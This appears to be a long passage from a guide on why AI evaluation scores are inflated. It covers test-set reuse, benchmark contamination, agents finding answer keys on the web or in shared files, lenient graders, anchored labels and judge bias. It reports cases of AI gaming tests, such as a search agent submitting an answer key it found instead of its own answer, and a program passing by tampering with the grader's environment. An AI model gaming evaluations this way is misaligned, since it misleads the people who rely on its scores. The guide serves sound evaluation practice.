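Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, so those scores should be badly inflated. To test this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images fell by 4 to 10 percent for a broad range of models.

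The pattern among the models suggests that something other than overfitting caused this drop. The newest models had benefited from the most years of test-set reuse, so overfitting should have made their scores drop the most, but they dropped the least. The same team found this pattern again in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which rebuilt the test set of a much larger image collection. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on both tests, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. The team concluded that the models were sensitive to small differences between the old and new images.

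Kaggle provides broader evidence, because every contest has a public leaderboard that entrants can use repeatedly and a final test that Kaggle uses once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the two across 120 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Hardt's attack is possible, but contestants who are trying to solve the actual problem rarely do anything that damaging.

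Classifiers make similar errors, which is one reason a test set stays useful after repeated testing. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found this effect both in theory and in experiments. It should help product teams too, since versions of a prompt also fail on many of the same cases.

But product teams don't have test sets large enough to protect them. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. Even if researchers tried 1,000 models with independent errors and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the best would score only about 0.6 points too high. Under the same assumptions, the best of 20 prompts tested on 50 cases would score about 10 points too high. Hu and Tang saw the same effect of size when they let models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds. The final scores were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on unseen cases with 16 selection cases, and 1 to 5 points above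 with 256.

A product team also learns more from each test than a Kaggle contestant, who sees a score but not the correct answers. The shop's team can read every conversation its judge got wrong, along with the expert's verdict. Researchers comparing classifiers could still pick the best one after every score had dropped, but the shop needs an accurate score to estimate how many forbidden refunds its judge will miss.

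Choosing a prompt by score is even riskier when the test has only five forbidden promises. A judge prompt that catches half of all such promises and never raises a false alarm has a 19 percent chance of scoring 98 percent or more. If the team tried 20 such prompts and their misses were independent, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one scored that high and a 47 percent chance that at least one scored 100 percent.

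## Test answers that models learned in training or can look up

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test answers. A contaminated model can score near 100 percent on the first attempt, even with no test case in its prompt and no repeated tuning. A product can also find the answers during the test, on the web or in shared files.

Neither problem is likely to affect the shop's 98 percent score, because the 50 test conversations come from private support logs and the judge has no search tool. Teams that take their test cases from public benchmarks are most at risk.

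Public documents and old support pages are a less obvious source of test answers. A model that learned the shop's help page in training can legitimately use it, but the score will be too high if the test repeats the page's own questions while customers ask new ones.

Private test cases can also end up in training data. A team that fine-tunes a model, which means adjusting the model itself rather than its prompt, may use a log that includes the test conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists data from users who opted in among the model's training data, so an employee who has opted in and pastes test cases into a chat could expose a later model to them.

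### Test questions that models can recite

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study of four public base models, provides unusually direct evidence of contamination. A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained to be a chatbot. Developers build chat models from base models, so products may retain what the base model memorized.

The researchers gave each base model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered, which testing software normally prevents. A base model usually makes up more questions in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the input.

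A case counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The wording had to match, though capitalization and spacing could differ. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just any working program. After solving one of these problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including the original misspelling "examble".

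The study covered 20 benchmarks. It also calculated an adjusted score, which marks every leaked case wrong and leaves the number of cases unchanged.

| Model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

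The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. On HumanEval alone, its score drops from 100 to 3.66.

### Why the adjusted score is a lower bound

ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.66 percent may understate its ability, because the adjustment counts every leaked problem as a failure, and the model might have solved some of them anyway. Of the 164 problems, 158 leaked. ERNIE solved all six of the others, so it received the highest adjusted score possible, 6 out of 164.

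Other benchmarks have more unleaked cases, so they allow a better comparison. The published figures are enough to work out ERNIE's accuracy on leaked and unleaked cases separately:

| Benchmark | Cases leaked | Reported score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked cases | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86–87% |
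| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE did almost as well on the unleaked cases, so the leak may have added only a few points, even though the adjusted scores are more than 70 points lower. On GPQA-Main, fewer cases leaked, but the leak seems to have added about 9 points. A leak can raise scores more on a harder test because the model would otherwise get more answers wrong.

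If the leaked cases were left out of all 20 benchmarks instead of marked wrong, ERNIE would average about 84 and return to first place. That average is probably too high, because the remaining cases may include leaks that the strict rule missed. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8 percent of the HumanEval+ questions, but reproduced both the question and the exact reference solution in only 6.1 percent of cases. Its adjusted score on HumanEval+ is 78.66, although it had largely memorized the problems. The adjusted score is therefore a lower bound only if the search found every leak.

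The rule can also overcount leakage. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. Each of the four models reproduced 12.6 to 14.4 percent of the test. The study says these matches are not evidence of leakage, but it still marks them wrong in its adjusted averages. The matches account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

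Most products run on chat models or agents, for which the study has less direct evidence. Its researchers checked whether two agents stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on 1. An automatic judge counted these matches, and some may be good guesses.

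### A deliberate leak through fine-tuning

Nobody can test a version of ERNIE that never saw the benchmarks. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a leak directly in *Chasing Shadows* by creating one on purpose. They fine-tuned a small model, CodeT5+, to find security vulnerabilities in code, using three public datasets. For each dataset, they then trained five more versions, adding 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the test cases to the training data.

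F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of vulnerabilities the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Leaking 20 percent of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as more cases leaked. The mixture formula for leaked prompts predicts the same pattern for accuracy.

The leaky versions went through their training data ten times, so they had a good chance to memorize it. A model that is trained on a test page only once, as part of a huge training set, may memorize none of it. Evertz and colleagues also tested seven public models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes. No model completed any of them, even approximately, although the code came from well-known public projects. So public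 test cases may be contaminated, but a team shouldn't assume they are.

A team can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so it has to look for signs of memorization. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. They trained models on 300 questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, then tried to tell these apart from 300 similar questions held out of training. Their preferred method, which compares answer options written by the model with the originals, had an F1 score between 0.82 and 0.88 on questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

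Hidayat and colleagues' method flagged 35 percent of questions in the full MMLU for a DeepSeek model. It flags a question if the model reproduces even one answer option. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a strict rule, under which a newer DeepSeek model leaked less than 0.1 percent. Because both the models and the rules differ, these contamination rates are hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind each one.

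Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data. But Li, Li and Zhou (2026) point out in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* that paraphrased or translated questions can get past the filters and still raise scores. Cases written after a model's training cutoff avoid the problem. The shop could use last month's conversations, as long as they don't repeat old ones.

A lower score on cases from after the model's training cutoff is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that whether scores drop after the cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written, even when they come from the same source material.

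### Answers that an agent finds on the web

A training cutoff doesn't protect a test if the product can search the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on three public benchmarks. For about 3 percent of questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted it instead.

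When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. So few questions were affected that the overall score changes by half a point at most. The true effect may be larger, because they looked for copies on only one site. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took a wider sample of the web and reports that an ordinary web search returned both the question text and the answer for 13.8 percent of 513 MMLU questions.

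*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked every page that an agent opened for test answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 95 percent of these right, compared with 85 percent of the others. The leak added about 2.5 points to its overall score of 87 percent if the two groups were equally hard, and more if the questions with leaked answers were harder.

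According to the study, leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8 percent, and its score when no site likely to host benchmarks appeared in the search results, 20.8 percent. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could have added no more than 2 points. The rest of the difference may reflect how hard the questions were.

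Wang and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini Deep Research answered 99 of 100 medical exam questions correctly, and for 60 of them it had opened a page containing both the question and the answer. With search switched off, it still got 97 right, so the pages made little difference to the score. However, the model may have learned some of these old, public questions in training.

Restricting an agent to trusted sources doesn't always stop it from finding test answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to those exam questions. But it found 78 percent of the answers on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles. A team that writes test questions from the documents its product searches can expect a similar result. This is legitimate if the product's job is to find answers in those documents, but it is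 a leak if the search also returns the test's answer key.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model got eight right. Anthropic did the same for 11 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five were still right. Marking all 22 wrong would have scored both models too low, for the same reason that ERNIE's adjusted score is a lower bound.

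Agents can leave traces on the web that later runs can find. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a forum discussion, quotes Anthropic's observation that some shopping sites create a permanent page for every search query, even when no product matches. A later agent may find these pages and see what an earlier one searched for, which can reveal some of the steps toward an answer, though not necessarily the answer itself.

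Limiting a search to pages from before the test was published doesn't reliably prevent such leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that search engines' date filters are not enough for testing forecasts of past events. It recommends stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web with recorded dates.

### Answers in files, caches and memory

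An agent can find test answers without the web if they are in its own workspace. Suppose the shop gives its support assistant access to a shared folder with the refund policy, and someone saves the expert's labels there. The assistant may open the labels file while looking for the policy and use the answers, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' census experiment did. Old test reports and logs can also reveal the answers.

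A cache, which stores a model's earlier responses to save time and money, can hide the effect of removing a leak. When the team runs the test again, the software may return the old responses. The score then stays the same, and the team may wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect.

Some products also remember things between conversations. If the expert corrects the shop's assistant after a test and the assistant saves the correction, it may pass the same case next time without having become better at applying the policy. The assistant can also use saved corrections with real customers, but it won't have one for a new customer's problem. The shop can prevent this by restoring the assistant's memory, before each run, to its state before the first test.

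## Test sets that are too easy, unlike real use, or graded too leniently

A score can be too high even if no answer has leaked. The test cases may be easier than real ones, the grader may accept bad work, or the people who labeled the cases may have followed the judge's suggestions. Searching the prompt for test conversations won't reveal these faults, and a new test set made the same way will probably repeat them.

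### How the mix of cases sets the score

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores on different kinds of cases:

score = sum over all kinds of (share of the test × pass rate on that kind)

Take an assistant that gets 99 percent of simple questions right but only 70 percent of disputes:

| Simple questions in the test | Disputes in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 96% |
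| 70% | 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.5% |

The assistant is equally good in every row. A team can unintentionally build a test set like those in the top rows, because simple questions are easier to collect and quicker to label.

If one in ten real conversations is a dispute, 96 percent is a fair estimate of how often the assistant gets things right. It is misleading if half of them are disputes, or if a mishandled dispute costs the shop far more than a wrong answer about opening hours. Reporting the two pass rates separately lets readers weight them to match their own use. But a test of 50 cases with only five disputes would give a very rough estimate of the 70 percent pass rate on disputes.

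A judge's catch rate also depends on the mix of failure types, though not on the number of failures. Suppose the shop's judge catches 95 percent of open promises ("you'll get your money back") and 40 percent of hints ("don't worry, you won't be out of pocket"). On a test with four open promises and one hint, its expected catch rate is 84 percent. If half of the forbidden promises in live conversations are hints, its expected catch rate there is 67.5 percent.

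### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado for advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3 percent accurate. Workado sold the tool mainly to marketers and other writers. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the tool used a model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis and put online. The students had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

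The 98.3 percent came from the students' tests on academic text. They had kept the training datasets out of these tests, so nothing in the complaint suggests a leak. The students had also tested the model on other kinds of text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Workado still used the 98.3 percent figure to sell a tool for checking marketing copy, including text from models such as Claude and Bard, whose output the students had not used in training. The company ran no tests on the kind of text its customers submitted.

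The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) attributes the gap to the training data, which prepared the model to classify only academic text. The academic test couldn't show this weakness because it contained the same kind of text.

The figures in the FTC's complaint suggest that the tool did better than chance, though far worse than advertised. When the FTC announced the case, it described 53 percent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2 percent is the catch rate, the share of AI-written texts that the tool flagged. If half of the texts were AI-written and both published figures come from the same test, the tool correctly recognized about 96 percent of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), whereas a coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of them.

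The FTC's final order, approved by three votes to none, forbids Workado to advertise the accuracy of its detection tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Many product teams risk relying on the same kind of evidence as Workado when they adopt a ready-made judge and quote the seller's score without testing the judge on their own conversations.

### Test questions written by a model

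A team without real conversations can ask a language model to write some. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain complains that most teams ask for "50 test queries" and get generic questions that don't represent their users. Husain recommends first studying real logs to work out which features of a request matter, then generating cases that vary those features.

For the refund assistant, the two approaches might produce cases like these:

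| Case from a bare request to a model | Case based on a real log |
|---|---|
| "Hello, I bought a sweater last week and would like to return it. Could you explain your refund policy?" | "lamp came broken AND the mug, your colleague said money back for both?? its been 6 weeks" |

The first customer has one problem, describes it fully and asks about the policy. The second has two problems that fall under different rules, refers to an earlier promise that the assistant can't see, and may have missed a deadline. An assistant could handle 50 customers like the first without a mistake and still promise the second a refund that the policy forbids.

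Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated questions with students' own questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical generated question asked which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Session end date?".

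Kucia and Gawlik then checked how often the chatbot's search put the right page among its top five results. It did so for 82 to 90 percent of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53 to 55 percent of the students' questions. The generated test also gave its highest score, 90 percent, to the wrong method, a combination of keyword search and search by meaning. On the students' questions, this combination did slightly worse than search by meaning alone in the same software, and it took 1.7 times as long.

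Even the 53 to 55 percent overstates how well the search works. A quarter of the students' scorable questions needed the same page, the academic calendar. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would have found the right one 54.5 percent of the time, as often as the best search method. The scores also leave out 157 of the 322 student questions, because no single page in the collection answered them. Many of these needed live data or personal details. A good chatbot should say that it can't answer such questions, but the generated set never tested this, because a model that writes questions from documents produces only questions the documents can answer.

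The students' questions came from a survey, so they may be shorter than what students would type into the chatbot. Generated questions also aren't always easier. For class schedules, the search did better on the students' questions because their broad keywords matched the main schedule page.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) is more positive about generated tests for systems that look up documents before answering. It found them fairly reliable for tuning the search, especially when the questions resembled people's questions in format and difficulty, but unreliable for comparing the models that write the answers. The Warsaw questions didn't resemble the students' at all, which may explain why they were misleading even for choosing a search method.

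### Simulated customers who are too helpful

Many tests of AI agents use a language model to play the customer. One is τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced its simulated customers with 451 real people. The people and the models played the same customers on 165 tasks, with the same agent and automatic grader.

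The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, rarely expressed uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would push back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". When models also rated the conversations, they gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18 percent of the scale.

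More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A team that switches simulators between two tests could mistake such a difference for a change in its product.

### Simple questions and consistent answers

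A test of simple questions can still expose faults if the team chooses the questions well and asks them more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

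The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 percent. Three of the 18 models show how the gap grows:

| Model | One try at one question | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at all four versions, all correct |
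|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question lowered these scores by only a few points. Requiring correct answers to the variants as well lowered them much more, even though the variants were about as hard as the originals. Among the 12 best models, exactly one version caused trouble in 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure. A test with one randomly chosen version of each question would miss such a fault three times out of four. The shop would therefore probably learn more from rewording its 50 conversations than from running the judge on them again.

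The 16-answer standard is severe. People who tried the original questions got 90.8 percent right with one attempt each, so few of them would probably answer correctly 16 times in a row. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the scores lower than they would be on simple questions in general. And 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, while the shop's judge doesn't have to read images. But even on families without images, the nine best models fell short of perfect, scoring between 83 and 97 percent by the same standard.

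### Graders that reward doing nothing

Some customers in τ-bench's airline tasks ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse. The grader checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent.

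The shop's evaluation has the same gap. Its judge fails a conversation only if the assistant promises a forbidden refund. An assistant that answered every customer with "I can't help with that" would pass 100 percent of the time. Those verdicts would be correct, but they wouldn't measure whether the assistant does its job. The team needs a second check that fails the assistant when it refuses a refund the policy allows.

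Other faults lie in the grading software itself:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| An error counts as a pass | The judge times out, and the software records "pass" because the reply doesn't contain the word "fail". |
| Errors drop out of the total | The assistant crashes on 10 of 50 cases and passes 39 of the other 40. The report shows 97.5 percent instead of 78. |
| The grader looks for a word and ignores "not" | The expected answer is "refundable", and the reply is "This item is not refundable." |
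| Listing every answer works | "You may get a refund, a replacement or store credit" contains whichever answer the grader expects. |
| The grader believes the product | The assistant says it has cancelled the order, and nothing checks the order system. |
| One success in several tries is enough | A case passes if any of four attempts is correct. |
| The threshold is too loose | A rule that 90 percent of 13 checks must succeed gives full marks with one failure. |

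The first fault can fit in a single line of code:

```
verdict = "fail" if "fail" in reply else "pass"
```

This line counts an empty reply as a pass, so if the shop's judge were offline for the whole test, every conversation would pass and the alignment score would be 90 percent. A safer version accepts only the two exact verdicts and reports anything else as an error. Kelly and colleagues count failed and empty outputs as wrong answers, so these outputs stay in the total and can't raise the score.

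Accepting the best of several tries can greatly raise weaker models' scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-ranked model in Kelly and colleagues' main results, got 68.7 percent right on one try and 83.6 percent when one correct answer in four was enough. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a loose threshold under which a provably wrong circuit design received full marks.

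Expert review doesn't remove all such faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written graders, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Developers had screened the tasks and discarded many with poor tests, yet a year later the tests for 26 of the 500 still accepted wrong solutions. In another case, a program that solved nothing scored 100 percent on three well-known coding benchmarks because it could modify the environment in which the graders ran their tests. Two of the rules in *Veritas* require new graders to fail a product that does nothing and one that only claims success.

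### Why strict graders matter less here

Graders also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 faults in the graders of one test suite, of which 24 caused them to reject good work and two caused them to accept bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failing grades in five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer, and found that 15.3 percent of those grades were wrong, either because the grader had rejected acceptable work or because the task was broken.

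Wrongly failing correct answers lowers a score, so it can't explain a near-perfect one. If an assistant passes 49 of 50 cases, the grader can have wrongly failed at most one, but it may have wrongly passed any of the other 49.

The usual way of checking a grader also tends to miss lenient errors. The people who built the product read the cases it failed and complain if the grader was wrong, but few people complain about a pass. The audit of computer-use benchmarks covered only failures, as did a check by Kelly and colleagues, in which a second company's model reviewed the answers their judge had marked wrong. Such checks can find good answers that a grader rejected, but not bad answers that it accepted.

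### Labels that follow the judge

An alignment score is informative only if the expert reaches her verdicts without seeing the judge's. To save time, a team may show her each conversation with the judge's verdict filled in and ask her to correct any mistakes. Her labels then depend partly on the judge they are supposed to test.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 people. Participants read excerpts from community conversations and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

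People who worked unaided agreed with 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. People who saw those labels as suggestions agreed with 81 to 87 percent, and it made little difference whether the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases.

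The suggestions may have corrected some mistakes by helping people notice themes they had overlooked. Even then, the higher score would not show how well GPT-4 agrees with people who judge for themselves. Participants also took longer with the suggestions, partly because they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

The effect on an alignment score follows a simple formula. If a is the agreement with an unaided expert, and the expert gives way to the judge in a share s of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, then:

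observed agreement = a + s × (1 − a)

In the experiment, the suggestions removed roughly 70 to 80 percent of the disagreement. If the shop's expert gave way in 70 percent of disagreements, a judge with a true agreement of 90 percent would score 97 percent. She would probably give way less often, because she knows the refund policy well, while the participants were paid online workers doing a subjective task. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts may be better at resisting suggestions.

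A second expert won't expose the problem if both experts see the same suggestions. In the experiment, all five people agreed with 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and with 38 percent when the labels were highlighted on the screen. Agreement rose because everyone was following the same model's suggestions, so it wasn't the sign of reliable labels that it normally is.

### Doubtful cases that disappear

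A team can also raise an alignment score by removing the cases that people find hard to label. Suppose the shop had started with 60 conversations, and the expert set ten aside because the policy was unclear. The judge agrees with her on 49 of the remaining 50, or 98 percent. If it matched her best guess on only five of the other ten, its agreement on all 60 would be 90 percent.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much such a filter can change a test. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 question families and dropped 64 because too few people had solved the original question, then another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. Human accuracy on the original questions was 80.3 percent before the filtering and 90.8 percent on those that remained. This filtering is reasonable for a benchmark of simple questions with clear answers. But a shop can't filter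 its customers this way, so a judge that will be used on every live conversation needs a test that includes the unclear ones.

A team can still be right to remove a case that has no defensible answer, but it should report how many cases it removed and why. "49 of 50, after we set aside 10 of 60 as unclear" gives a manager a much better idea of the judge than "98 percent" does.

### Models that grade their relatives

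Even when the test labels are correct, a judge model can be biased if it is related to the model it grades. Many teams train a small, cheap model on a large model's answers, then use the large model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favors the model trained on its answers.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a "student" for each large model by fine-tuning a copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on its answers. Finally, the large models compared the students' answers to new questions and picked winners.

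Li and colleagues measured the bias by comparing a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 percent of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. The bias score is the average of this excess over both judges.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Bias score |
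|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for the GPT and Gemini models. The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even when each judged its own student, so a relationship between the judge and the model it grades doesn't always cause favoritism.

The judges seem to respond to style, although they could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked directly. A small classifier trained to identify which student had written an answer was right 82.4 percent of the time, so each student's answers did have recognizable features. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove those stylistic features cut the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

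The bias was smallest on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics. It disappeared when the researchers put the large model's answers into the small model's prompt as examples instead of training it on them. The shop's judge grades against a written policy, and nobody has fine-tuned the assistant on the judge's answers, so this bias is unlikely to explain the assistant's 98 percent score. The risk is greater for a team that grades the tone or helpfulness of a fine-tuned model.

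Instructions to the judge may not be enough to correct its bias toward related models. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's choices against human judgments and found that it wrongly preferred a related model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected one, by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.3 points after they changed the judge's prompt to reduce the bias, but 7.3 points when they adjusted its scores using a separate set of examples.

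## Finding the cause of a near-perfect score

Leaked answers, a weak test and a good judge can each produce a score of 98 percent, but changing the prompt or the test affects the score differently in each case. The seven checks below start with the quickest. The first five need no new labels, the sixth needs a few, and the last can take an expert many hours. A team that finds one fault should still finish the quick checks, because faults can occur together.

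Before starting, the team should save the prompt, the test file and the outputs, switch off any cache, and run the unchanged judge a second time. If two of the 50 verdicts change between these runs, a later change of two verdicts means very little. The model also has to stay the same. *Validate Evaluator* recommends specifying an exact model version, because providers update their models without notice. Husain and Shankar also offer an audit that a coding agent can run on a team's evaluation setup. They say it will catch common problems but isn't a complete solution.

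### 1. Recount the results by group

The recount starts with checking that the test file has 50 cases and that the software sent 50 requests and received 50 valid verdicts. If the file has 60 cases, someone needs to find out what happened to the other ten.

Next, the team counts the results separately for each of the expert's two verdicts. The shop's judge, which scored 98 percent overall, is right on 4 of 5 forbidden promises and 45 of 45 good conversations. *Validate Evaluator* tells teams to keep revising a judge until it is right on more than 90 percent of each class, and sets a minimum of more than 80 percent. The shop's judge catches exactly 80 percent of the failures, so it misses even the minimum.

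The team can also group the test cases by type, author, date and length. If nearly all of them belong to one easy type, the test is probably too easy. If the judge often got hinted promises wrong on the development set but gets them all right on the test, some of those test cases may be in its prompt. If the longest conversations score best, the software may be counting timeouts as passes.

Comparing the test score with the development score can also help find the cause. According to *AI Evals*, a test score far below the development score is a reason to suspect overfitting, although small samples and differences between the two sets can also cause a gap. The shop's test score is higher, at 98 percent against 94 on the development set. Luck can explain a four-point difference, but a much larger one in this direction would suggest that the test set is easier or that its answers have leaked.

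Small groups make this check unreliable. A team that sorts 50 conversations by ten different features will probably find some group that looks odd by chance, so the recount is most useful for choosing which cases to read.

### 2. Run systems that can't do the task

A system with no ability to do the task should get a poor score, and it takes only minutes to confirm that it does. For the shop's judge, three such systems are useful:

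| System | Expected alignment score | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty reply every time | 0%, with 50 errors | The software counts missing verdicts as passes. |
| Returns "pass" every time | 90% | The test contains even fewer failures than the team thought. |
| The real judge, with the conversation removed from its input | 90% or less | Something other than the conversation reveals the verdict. |

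To test the shop's assistant instead, the team would run one that refuses every request.

The score alone isn't enough to assess the third system, because so many of the correct verdicts are "pass". The team should also check which conversations the judge marks "fail" when it can't read them. If it marks only two, and both are among the expert's five failures, the probability of that happening by luck is less than 1 percent. The team should then look for a file name, status field or note that reveals the answer.

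Withholding the question can also expose answers that a model learned in training. Slides by Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of a public programming task, reproduced the task's text and the reference solution.

Another quick test is to reverse the expert's verdicts on a few cases in the test file and run the real judge again. The judge's verdicts should stay the same, so its score should fall. If its verdicts change to match the reversed labels, the software is sending the labels to the judge. This test would detect an example store that reads from the test file, but not examples pasted into the prompt by hand, because those keep their old verdicts.

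Removing the conversation from the test input doesn't expose examples pasted into the judge's prompt either. A judge with the jacket conversation in its prompt can match it to the test case only if the test input also includes that conversation.

### 3. Read 20 passing cases in full

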